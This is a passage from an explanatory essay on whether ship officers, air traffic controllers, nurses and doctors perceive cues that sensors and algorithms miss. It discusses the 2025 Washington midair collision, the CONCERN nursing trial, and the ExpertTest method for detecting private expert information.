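Sceptics can take this to mean that agreement with a system is largely a matter of taste, though a preferred distance may reflect knowledge. A controller who likes an extra mile between aircraft, for example, may have learned how often crews are slow to comply. The trials measured how controllers received the advice, so they cannot show whether the extra distance is a useful safety margin or a habit. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that software which only imitates individuals could make the whole system less efficient, and recommend checking its performance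 separately. They still want controllers to be able to change the advice, and think this is worth a slight loss of performance.

### When the eye is wrong

People often misjudge what they see from a window. Cai and Liu (2013), in *Research on Visual Sense of the Officer On Watch*, asked 20 people at Kobe University in Japan to estimate the distance to nine objects in good visibility. Fifteen were candidates for a pilot's licence who had worked at sea, and five were students who had not. The table gives each group's average estimate for four of the objects.

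| Actual distance | Over 15 years at sea | 1 to 3 years at sea | No time at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 m | 144 m | 143 m | 156 m |
| 281 m | 607 m | 617 m | 370 m |
| 523 m | 443 m | 350 m | 300 m |
| 981 m | 950 m | 933 m | 671 m |

The object at 281 metres was about as far away as the yacht was when the Pride of Bilbao's officer first saw her. It had nothing near it for comparison, and individual estimates of its distance ranged from 200 to 1,300 metres. Cai and Liu conclude that experience at sea does not necessarily help, and that estimates by eye are unreliable on open water, where reference points are scarce. The experienced groups were closer on average for the two most distant objects in the table, but individual estimates still varied widely, from 340 to 1,700 metres for the object at 981 metres.

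An officer can answer that nobody needs to judge distance by eye when radar measures it. Sight is for noticing a vessel that radar has missed or seeing which way a ship is pointing, and the experiment tested neither. Its objects were also all within a kilometre, while ships usually start to manoeuvre when they are miles apart. The results count against using sight for measurements that an instrument can take, and Cai and Liu themselves recommend radar as an aid to the look-out rather than a replacement for it.

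A collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 is harder to dismiss. An Army helicopter hit a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The controller had made the helicopter crew responsible for seeing and avoiding the jet, a practice called visual separation. Bramble (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains for the NTSB why neither crew saw the other aircraft in time.

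The controller first told the helicopter crew that the jet was just south of a bridge, at 1,200 feet and headed for runway 33. Several aircraft were visible in that area, and the crew probably could not tell which one he meant. He also said the jet was "circling", a sign that it would turn towards a different runway, but static drowned out the word. Only 5 to 7% of arrivals from the south landed on runway 33, so the instructor pilot was probably looking for an aircraft headed for runway 1.

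The controller later asked whether the crew had the jet in sight, without saying where to look. He then told them to pass behind it, but another transmission blocked most of the sentence. The instructor replied that he had the aircraft in sight and asked to maintain visual separation, and the controller agreed.

The crew were wearing night-vision goggles with a narrow field of view, and the jet's lights appeared among the city's. The jet also seemed hardly to move, because two aircraft on a steady collision course each stay at the same point in the other's window. This can make the most dangerous aircraft the hardest to notice.

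The instructor who said "in sight" was almost certainly looking at the wrong aircraft, and the controller had no way to check. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes in the probable cause the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation" and a helicopter route placed too close to the approach path. The helicopter was also flying above the route's maximum altitude, and the controller was doing two jobs at once.

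Defenders of the operator can point out that the instruments helped little. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of nearby traffic, but it was designed not to recommend a manoeuvre at such a low altitude, and the airline did not allow them to turn in response to a traffic warning alone. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could show other aircraft, but they wore them strapped to their thighs and probably did not look at them. Bramble also thinks that hearing the missing words "pass behind" could have prompted the helicopter crew to ask a question or search more widely.

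The NTSB asked for better training in when to use visual separation, clearer conflict alerts for controllers, and traffic displays with audible warnings in more cockpits. It did not recommend a ban on visual separation. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that investigators said newer collision-avoidance systems for airliners and helicopters could have significantly reduced the risk.

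## The case that sensors and models will capture the cues

People who hold the third view expect newer equipment to capture most of the cues that only operators perceive today. They argue that a cue described as inaccessible to software is often just one that nobody has connected yet. Once a sensor or model supplies the cue, it moves from U, the operator's private information, to X, the system's inputs.

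Engineers are trying to capture these cues by fitting transmitters to vehicles, pointing cameras at what people look at, estimating what another crew will do next, and using records of the operator's own behaviour. The last approach has the best evidence behind it, but it also depends most on the operator.

### Transmitters and shared routes

The fire truck in the LaGuardia collision had no transponder. FAA's *Enhancing Surface Safety* explains that a vehicle transmitter sends the vehicle's precise location and call sign to the tower. Without one, the vehicle appears on the controller's screen as a blue diamond with no name. FAA's *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters (VMATs)* (2025) brought the equipment to airports' attention ten months before the collision.

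In May, the FAA (2026) announced that it would spend $16.5 million on transmitters for all of its own airport vehicles, which number about 1,900, or roughly $8,700 per vehicle. The vehicles work at 44 airports with surveillance systems like LaGuardia's and at 220 others that have or will get a different system. The FAA set no completion date because the work depends on the supply of transmitters.

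The money does not cover airport-owned vehicles, such as the LaGuardia fire truck. The FAA reminded airports that they could use federal grants for those vehicles and said more than 50 airports had expressed interest. It did not say how many fire trucks now carry a transmitter.

If each of the seven emergency vehicles had carried a transmitter, LaGuardia's system would have had seven identified targets instead of two blurred ones, but it still would not have received the controller's spoken clearance to cross.

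Ships could share their planned routes as well as their positions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) recommends a standard way for ships to communicate their routes and intentions, and data sharing over VDES, a newer radio system related to AIS. A ship would send its next few waypoints, and software on other ships would project its movement along that route instead of along a straight line.

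In the crossing described earlier, a straight-line projection predicts a collision in 20 minutes. But if the other ship's route turns north in 10 minutes, the two ships will then be on parallel courses and never come closer than 2.8 miles. An advisory system with that route would not need to recommend a manoeuvre.

Now suppose her route continues straight to the east. She must give way, which means leaving the route she broadcast. That plan shows where she would go if there were no other traffic, so own ship can't use it to predict whether she will turn. Her officer could broadcast the avoiding manoeuvre as a new plan, but this takes time when the officer is busiest, and until the update arrives, every other ship's software will use the old route.

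Shared routes could still expose some mistakes early. If the tanker Ovit had broadcast her unsafe route, a coastguard computer could have run the same check as her own chart system and raised the alarm before she reached the bank. But the yacht Ouzo would probably have broadcast nothing.

### Cameras and combined sensors

Cameras need no cooperation from the other vessel. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews how engineers combine cameras with other sensors on ships. The table summarises the strengths and weaknesses the paper lists.

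| Sensor | Strength | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Detailed colour images at medium range | Haze, rain, snow, darkness and glare |
| Thermal camera | Finds targets at night | Heavy rain and hot backgrounds |
| S-band radar | Long range in bad weather | Waves; it also resolves small targets poorly |
| X-band radar | Picks out small boats and buoys | Waves, rain and snow |
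| Lidar (laser ranging) | Precise shapes at short range | Haze, rain, snow and reflections from the water |

The trouble with haze is easy to express. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for the brightness g of a point in a hazy picture:

g = f × t + A × (1 − t)

Here f is the brightness the point would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and t is the share of light that gets through. The contrast between a yacht and the sea behind it shrinks in proportion to t, which falls exponentially with distance in even haze. If 30% of the light gets through over one mile, 9% gets through over two and less than 3% over three. Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies the noise in the picture.

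A visible-light camera therefore fails in much the same fog as the officer's eyes. But unlike the lookout on the Pride of Bilbao, it needs no time to adapt to the dark, and it covers every sector without fatigue. A colour camera can also distinguish a red sidelight from a green one, so software can use the same cue that officers use at night to judge which way a ship is pointing. A thermal camera may detect the boat by its heat, but it cannot distinguish the colours of the sidelights.

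Combining sensors helps because they fail in different conditions. Software can match each vessel the camera detects with the AIS reports from the same area, and a vessel with no match is not broadcasting. Radar can then measure the vessel's distance, which people judge badly by eye. But in thick fog and a rough sea, both the camera and the radar can miss a small boat.

Engineers often add artificial haze, rain or darkness to clear pictures to get enough training data for such conditions. A detector that works in artificial fog may do worse in real fog. Liu and colleagues list standard tests for restricted visibility among the field's open problems, along with detecting small objects and accounting for uncertainty when sensors disagree. The Orca AI trial is an encouraging start on detecting small objects.

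Hospitals could monitor patients in a similar way. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes FORSEE, a Dutch project that is developing a camera to detect deterioration on an ordinary ward, where most patients are recovering from open-heart surgery. In principle, such a camera could detect the restlessness or loss of colour that worries nurses. Trials with patients would need to test whether it does so reliably in poor light and on different skin tones.

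Multimodal models, which process images and text together, might recognise many such cues without separate training for each one. This is still a research aim at sea, and Liu and colleagues list whole-scene understanding by vision-language models among their future directions. Besides describing a harbour scene correctly, a model would have to detect the detail that matters to the officer, early enough to change a decision.

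### Estimating what another crew will do

A camera cannot show whether a ship is about to turn, and many collision-avoidance programs assume that she will carry on. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that first rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision if the other ship kept her current velocity. It then rules out more velocities to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and velocity.

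That margin handles radar error better than it handles another ship's decision to turn. A ship that turns 60 degrees at a steady 12 knots changes its velocity by 12 knots, so a margin large enough to include the turn would be as large as the ship's speed and would forbid many safe manoeuvres. The planner can instead recalculate once the turn begins. *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) describes an earlier program that also reacts, switching to an emergency mode when another ship does not follow the rules.

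Other programs estimate the chance that the ship will comply. Suppose the ship to the north-west is a cargo ship, so the Dover Strait figures give starting odds of about two to one that she will turn. Suppose that after ten minutes, 60% of the ships that will give way have changed course by at least 5 degrees, and 5% of the others also show such a change, because they wander or their data are noisy. Bayes' law multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, like the one for nurses' worry. This ratio is the chance of the observation if she gives way, divided by its chance if she does not.

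If the program detects a change of 5 degrees, it multiplies the odds by 60/5, or 12, which raises them to 24 to one, a 96% chance that she is giving way. If it detects no change, it multiplies the odds by 40/95, and the chance falls to 46%. The program can repeat this with each new report, as long as it does not count several readings of the same slow drift as separate evidence.

A larger turn is much less likely to be noise, so it can be confirmed sooner. This is one reason officers should make their turns obvious. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) builds the same requirement into software, which must make a large turn whenever it gives way so that other ships can recognise the manoeuvre.

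Before the other ship maneuvers, the program has much less evidence. It sets the starting odds that the ship will give way from the ship's type, the location, the traffic and how similar ships behaved there in the past, then gradually lowers them as time passes without a turn. Two cargo ships with the same history get the same estimate even if the officer on one bridge is asleep. The same calculation could include a confused radio reply if someone transcribed it and knew how much more often confused crews fail to give way.

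*Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) notes that the rules are sometimes ambiguous about which vessel should give way, which is a problem for programs that assign every ship one of two roles. The paper's planner instead estimates how the other vessel intends to pass and, when that estimate is uncertain, chooses its own movements partly to get more information about that intention.

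A human driver who edges forward at a junction does something similar. At sea, the method could conflict with the COLREGs' rules on holding course and avoiding small changes. A program that makes small movements to test another crew's response may also confuse that crew. The method suits small autonomous craft better than advisory systems on merchant ships, where an officer may have to explain the manoeuvre to an investigator.

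### Learning the warning signs at airports

At airports the rules are stricter and controllers direct the traffic, so software has fewer intentions to guess. In *World2Rules*, Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026) tried to learn which arrangements of aircraft on the ground are dangerous. Their program produces rules that a person can read. One is, in effect, that an aircraft landing on a runway may collide with another that is crossing it.

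The system learns from accident and incident reports and from records of routine traffic. A language model first turns each report into simple facts, such as which aircraft was landing and on which runway. A vision-language model does the same for pictures of airports with ordinary traffic drawn on them. Experts decide beforehand what kinds of facts the models may use.

Both models make mistakes, so a separate logic program checks their output. It pairs an incident with a routine scene and searches for a rule that marks the incident as dangerous and the routine scene as safe. If no such rule exists, it discards the pair. It then adds the surviving pairs one at a time, keeping only examples that some set of rules can still classify without error, and drops any rule that explains less than a fifth as many incidents as the best one. With 300 reports, it produced 15 rules.

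Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 of them real, which contained 44 dangerous examples and 44 safe ones. The rules caught 39 of the dangerous examples (88.6%) and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines the share of dangers caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 94.0%, compared with 70.4% for rules that the language model GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports. More reports helped, since a version that learned from only ten caught about 36% of the dangerous examples.

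These results test only the program's rules, because the researchers entered the facts of each scenario by hand instead of using the language and vision models. The score therefore does not show how well the program would read a live picture of an airport. The program raised no false alarms in 44 safe examples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 7%, which would be far too high at an airport with hundreds of movements a day.

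The rule about crossing a runway during a landing describes the LaGuardia collision almost exactly. But World2Rules can only apply a rule to the data it receives, so it would have needed the transmitters first.

It also works from a single moment and does not follow how a scene develops. Gadget reports that the team plans to combine it with a program that forecasts where aircraft will go, which should give earlier warnings. In the near miss at Kennedy, a forecast based on past movements would still not have accounted for the controller's instruction to wait.

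### Reading nurses' concern from their records

Some private information shows in what operators do. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks on him more often and writes more down, and the hospital's computer records when she does so. The CONCERN early warning system uses these records to predict deterioration, without the nurse having to report her worry.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples. A nurse may take vital signs every two hours when the ward requires them every six. She may also withhold a heart drug because a patient's pulse is around 60 when it is usually around 90. A pulse of 60 is normal for most people and would add no points to an ordinary warning score, but withholding the drug shows that she considers it unusual for him.

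Colleagues often miss these signs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which explains the reasoning behind CONCERN, says that other staff rarely look at the comments nurses add to electronic records. With paper charts, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. CONCERN analyses the past 24 hours of records every hour and, much like the coloured sheet, puts a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, where every nurse and doctor on the team can see it.

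Researchers tested the system in a large randomised trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe the trial's design in an earlier version of the report, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. They randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, half to show the icon and half to carry on as usual. The trial ran for a year in each of the two health systems involved, between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

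| | Icon shown | Usual care | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower hazard |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower hazard |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher hazard |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 8.6% shorter |

The hazard of death is the risk at any given moment among patients still in hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 47%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the result amounts to one death prevented for every 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or in readmissions within 30 days. They report an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but their ratio of 0.914 implies a reduction of 8.6%.

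The rise in transfers to intensive care fits the idea that teams acted sooner, but it also makes the death count harder to interpret, because the analysis followed each patient only to the first of several possible bad events. A patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Such cases cannot explain the whole difference in deaths. At usual-care rates, the units with the icon would have had about 133 more deaths than they did, and they had only about 58 extra transfers.

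Other limits are harder to quantify. Patients often moved between units with the icon and units without it, so the researchers analysed individual stays instead of comparing whole units as planned. The pandemic delayed the trial at one site. Both health systems were urban, and nurses elsewhere may keep records differently. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* that a correction to the trial has been published, so anyone who relies on the exact figures should check them against it.

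Yin and colleagues also show how unusual the result is. They combined randomised trials of several kinds of monitoring outside intensive care and found that systems that predict deterioration with a statistical model had no clear effect on deaths (odds ratio 1.22, interval 0.61 to 2.31). The interval is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm, and they had very low confidence in these estimates. Their analysis of deaths used 13,716 observations, so it cannot have included CONCERN's 60,893.

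The trial compared CONCERN with no new alert, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' concern. A coloured icon based on vital signs might also have drawn the team's attention to sick patients. Wan and colleagues addressed part of this when they found that nurses' records and vital signs predicted deterioration better together than separately. They also tried a more elaborate model that grouped patients by the shape of their readings over time, but its predictions were much worse.

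CONCERN could also change the behaviour it measures. A red icon may lead nurses to check the patient more often, and the extra checks may keep the icon red. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns of such feedback loops in models that use clinicians' own actions as inputs. The CONCERN researchers thought record-keeping might shift and originally allowed for a new version of the model every three months. After a check partway through, they decided no update was necessary. That is reassuring for a year of use, but habits may take longer to change.

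CONCERN depends even more on the nurses themselves. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, said the system "would not work" without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a hospital cut its staff or let machines take all the readings, the extra checks would disappear from the records, and a deteriorating patient could look like one who worried nobody. The trial found a benefit even though hospitals were short of nurses, so the signal remains useful under some understaffing. CONCERN passes on a nurse's reaction to a cue such as the patient's pallor, but the software still does not detect the pallor itself.

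The method might work in other fields, such as air traffic control. If an approach controller has doubts about a crew and leaves five miles behind their aircraft instead of four, the wider gap appears in the radar data, and software could learn to notice it. The method would be harder to apply to a ship's officer who keeps going to the window, because those trips leave no such record.

### Skills of the body and knowledge of the group

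The sociologist Harry Collins gave a reason to think that sensors and models will continue to miss some cues. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is tacit only because nobody has put it into words, perhaps because they saw no need or wanted to keep it secret. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living among its members.

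Collins thought machines could handle the first two kinds. People can write down what they have left unsaid, and a machine can balance a bicycle differently from a person. His example of collective knowledge was cycling in traffic, where riders must understand conventions that vary by country and keep changing. He argued that nobody knew how to build a machine that could take part in a society well enough to acquire such knowledge.

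Many of the cues belong to his first two kinds. A nurse's unspoken worry is largely relational, which is why CONCERN can reveal it. The paper-makers at Frogmore Mill felt the damp sheet with their fingers, and a moisture sensor can replace the fingers if someone works out where on the machine to put it. But judging what a pilot's hesitation means, or whether a ferry captain will follow local custom instead of the COLREGs, is closer to collective knowledge.

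Proponents reply that software does not have to belong to a group to predict what its members will do. Rowell found the customs of Puget Sound ferry captains in AIS ship-tracking records without joining them. Models can learn conventions from large amounts of text and speech, much as a foreigner can learn local driving habits by watching traffic.

Prediction from traces works best for old, common customs. If the captains agreed tomorrow to pass on the other side, software would need a new set of encounters to detect the change, while a local pilot could learn of it from one conversation. Members of a group can also ask when they are unsure. A controller who hears a readback with a word missing can say "confirm you are holding" and find out at once, while a model that only receives the audio has to keep estimating.

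## How to test whether operators know something the data lack

An expert can predict less accurately than a formula, as Meehl's clinicians often did, and still have information that the formula cannot supply. Researchers therefore have to look directly for what operators know that the data lack, instead of comparing how often each is right.

### Less accurate but better informed

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate the problem with a small model. The outcome Y depends on the inputs X, the private information U and chance:

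Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm receives only X, so its best prediction is X. The expert perceives both X and U but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is positive (+1) or negative (−1):

expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + the expert's own noise

For example, two cases might both have an X of 1.5, while U is 0.8 in the first and −0.8 in the second. Any algorithm that receives only X must make the same prediction for both. The expert's predictions average 2 for the first case and 0 for the second, and the first outcome is indeed likely to be higher.

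In a simulation of this model, the algorithm's average squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Rescaling the expert's predictions to fit the outcomes as closely as possible lowered the expert's error only to 1.92. Combining the two can still do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Software that has X as an input can subtract sign(X) from the expert's prediction and add a quarter of the remainder to its own, which reduces its error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

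A second expert who ignored U and used only the sign of X would also have an average error of 2.67 with the numbers in this simulation. The two experts would be equally accurate, even though only the first has valuable private information.

### Swapping the expert's decisions

The test that Alur and colleagues propose starts from the assumption that the expert has nothing to add. Its null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same inputs, the expert's judgement is statistically independent of the outcome. With Ŷ for the expert's judgement, this is:

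Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

If the data contradict this, the expert knew something about the outcome that no algorithm could have computed from X, so the researchers don't need to build a rival algorithm. U produces this result only if it affects both the outcome and the judgement, so irrelevant details that an operator notices don't count. Skill with shared data doesn't count either. For example, a navigator who works out from AIS positions that one ship must keep clear of another has used only X.

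The procedure, called ExpertTest, first pairs cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so. It measures the expert's loss, for example by counting wrong decisions. Then it tosses a coin for each pair and, on heads, swaps the expert's two decisions, leaving the inputs and outcomes unchanged. It measures the loss again, and repeats the whole process of swapping and measuring many times. An expert with no private information could just as easily have made the two decisions the other way round, so the swapped versions should do about as well as the expert's actual decisions. The p-value is roughly the share of swapped versions that do better, with ties settled at random.

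In a small example, a doctor sees ten pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have identical inputs. The doctor admits one patient from each pair and sends the other home. Only one patient in each pair turns out to need hospital care, and the doctor admits the right one in nine of the ten pairs. Ten coin tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, of which one gets all ten pairs right and ten get exactly nine right. A doctor who decided by coin toss would therefore do at least this well with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%.

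Many real pairs provide no evidence, because a swap leaves the number of errors unchanged if both patients have the same outcome or the doctor makes the same decision about both.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency department

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. To help decide, doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and is calculated from nine inputs: sex, pulse, blood pressure, two blood tests, and whether the patient has fainted, passed black stools, or has heart failure or liver disease. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

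The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted within that time. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes. The table compares the doctors' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a given score.

| Decision | Admitted | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
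|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is right most often, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome, which the doctors were clearly trying to avoid. The rule that follows the guidelines is a fairer comparison. It is almost as sensitive as the doctors and admits fewer people needlessly. On accuracy alone, a hospital might reasonably conclude that the doctors added nothing to the score.

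ExpertTest gave a different answer. The next table counts the pairs in which a swap would have changed the number of errors.

| Pairs compared | Doctors right way round | Doctors wrong way round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

All the pairs in the first four rows had identical inputs. With 1,000 pairs, the doctors got 42 of the 44 informative ones right. By the calculation in the ten-pair example, a result that good would occur by chance about once in 18 billion attempts. The published p-value is much larger because the researchers used only 1,000 swapped versions, which cannot give a value much below 0.001.

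The result also does not depend on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to admit a healthy one, because a harmful swap always adds one error of each kind and a helpful one removes one of each.

The doctors almost certainly knew something that the nine inputs lacked, but the evidence comes from 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In the other 956, the doctors treated both patients the same way or both patients had the same outcome. The test is much better at showing that private information exists than at showing how many decisions it improves.

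The test also cannot identify what the doctors know. One candidate is the patient's use of blood-thinning medicine, which makes severe bleeding more likely and is not part of the score. A doctor can ask about it, but software could often find it in the patient's records. The information was private only in the sense that the score's nine inputs did not include it, and a hospital might capture some of it by adding a tenth input.

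Some of the doctors' advantage could have come from seeing exact readings. The score sorts pulse, blood pressure and the blood tests into bands, as early warning scores do, so two patients can have identical inputs in the test while the doctor sees different readings. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the exact readings. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, the doctors were right in 36 informative cases and wrong in six, so the bands do not explain the whole result. But no two patients now had exactly the same inputs, which creates another problem.

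### When the pairs do not match

Imperfectly matched pairs can make an expert seem to have private information they don't have. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with an expert who used only the three inputs available to the algorithm. When they forced all 500 cases into pairs, the test wrongly detected private information in every simulation, when it should have done so in only 5%. Many of the paired cases were so different that the expert could tell them apart from the inputs alone.

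The same could happen with ships. If a researcher pairs a ship due to pass at 0.2 miles with one due to pass at 0.6 miles, an officer who worries more about the first is only responding to the closest point of approach (CPA).

Keeping only the closest pairs reduces this risk but leaves less evidence. In another simulation, every pair matched perfectly and contained one case of each outcome. With 150 pairs, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an expert who got 60% of them right. With 25 pairs, the expert had to get about 75% right to be detected as often. A negative result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that operators have nothing to add.

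### Finding the cases where judgement helps

A hospital that wants to use doctors' private information needs to know which patients it helps with. Grouping patients with identical inputs is of limited use because most of the groups are too small. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,893 of the bleeding patients and found 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, most of them shared by only a handful of people.

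Their solution is to form larger groups of patients who look alike to algorithms, even if their inputs differ. They first choose a class of models that a hospital could realistically use. A group is "indistinguishable" if no model f in that class can predict much about who within the group will have the outcome:

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α, for every model f in the class

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. If the expert's judgement does vary with the outcome inside such a group, it adds something that all those models miss. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple regression on the expert's judgement will then beat the best of the models. Apart from an allowance of 2α, its squared error is lower by at least:

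4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

If half the patients in a group have the outcome and the models can do no better than a coin toss, the squared error is 0.25. Suppose an expert says yes to half the patients and is right 80% of the time. The expert's answers then have a covariance of 0.15 with the outcome, and using them lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.16. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the error falls by 0.01.

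For the bleeding patients, the researchers chose decision trees with at most three successive splits, and an algorithm sorted the patients into seven groups. They then checked the doctors' decisions on 724 patients they had set aside. The decisions still carried information within the groups, most of all in one. But using the doctors' decisions for every patient reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

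Consulting doctors selectively looked more promising. One policy asks for the doctor's decision only in the group where it helps most and automates the other 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 97.4% of the patients who had an adverse outcome and 53.6% of those who did not, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real patients, since guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%. They also compared 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so this one might do worse on new patients.

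The method can also detect expertise that involves no private information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied it to 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Like the algorithms, the radiologists saw only the X-rays, and their overall accuracy was about the same. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 patients, and the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in that group who did not have one.

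The radiologists also missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases in this group. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the algorithms were right about 106 patients. The radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. Their judgement contained information that the algorithms lacked, but simply letting them decide would have gained almost nothing. The answers counted as correct were the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so what looked like skill may have been habits common to the profession.

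A positive result from this method does not show whether a designer needs a better model or another input. The algorithms already had the X-rays, so only a better model was needed to interpret them. When a doctor knows about a medicine that was never recorded, the designer has to add that information as an input.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

ExpertTest assumes that the expert's decision does not change the outcome. The bleeding study comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, because emergency doctors decide on admission and a specialist usually decides whether a patient needs an urgent procedure. But a few admitted patients may have had a procedure even though they would have recovered at home, which makes an unnecessary admission look right. Others may have survived because of hospital care, which makes a correct admission look unnecessary.

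The problem is worse at sea. If an officer distrusts another ship and turns early, the record will show a safe passage whether or not the suspicion was justified.

The selective labels problem also affects the pairs that the test needs. When two hotline calls have identical records, a screener may send only one for investigation, and the outcome of the other stays unknown. If a researcher assumes that the child in the uninvestigated call was safe, every decision not to investigate will look correct, and screeners will seem better informed than they are.

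The bleeding study has a milder version of this flaw. It tracked readmissions only within the same group of hospitals, so some wrong discharges would have looked right because the patients went elsewhere. For a hotline, an agency could investigate a random sample of the calls that screeners would dismiss, though some families would then face an investigation for no good reason.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts ExpertTest to decisions meant to change the outcome. It examines advisers at Georgia State University who helped students stay on course for a degree, using software that flagged students at risk. An adviser's action counts as "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the software lacks, and it helps more because of the circumstances that information describes. For example, an adviser learned that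 a student could not walk far and helped plan a timetable with classrooms close together.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes cannot, on their own, establish whether operators know something the data lack. If students who receive help with a degree plan get better grades, advisers may have noticed who would benefit most. Or the plan might help everyone equally, and advisers might offer it at random. Both situations can produce identical records. ExpertTest can only identify actions that might be expertly targeted.

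The researchers had to look for links with both good and bad outcomes, because a struggling student may still get poor grades after an adviser notices and helps. They tested 20 types of adviser action using data from 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Helping with a degree plan and recommending a timetable were linked to better results. Three other types, such as telling students to correct their timetables, were linked to lower grades. These five types made up 67% of the actions the advisers recorded.

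It is easy to read too much into that percentage. It includes every action of the five types, whether or not the adviser used private information, and the five p-values were only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Students who already intend to return may be more likely to ask for a timetable, which would link timetables to returning without any insight from the adviser. The researchers matched students mainly on what the university knew when they enrolled, so an adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades would seem to have private information, even though software could easily receive those grades.

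The advisers' notes provide some evidence that the statistics cannot. They mention personal circumstances, money troubles and career plans, which supports the idea that advisers used information from their conversations. But advisers didn't have to write notes, and a note about a student's money troubles does not show that the adviser's response worked.

### What a test at sea or in a control centre would need

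Neither Schechtman and colleagues nor Alur and colleagues tested ships' officers or air traffic controllers. At sea, researchers could ask officers to write down, before either ship acts, whether they expect the other ship to give way. They could then pair encounters with nearly the same positions, courses, speeds and types of ship, and use AIS records to see what the other ship did. The movements of the officer's ship could still influence the other crew, so researchers would have to use only encounters in which the officer's ship held its course until it was clear whether the other would give way.

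A simulator makes matching easy because it can repeat an encounter exactly. But the other ship would have to give way in some runs and not in others, and the officer would have to be able to perceive some sign of the difference. The designers would have to choose that sign, so the test would show whether officers can read it, but not whether real ships show it.

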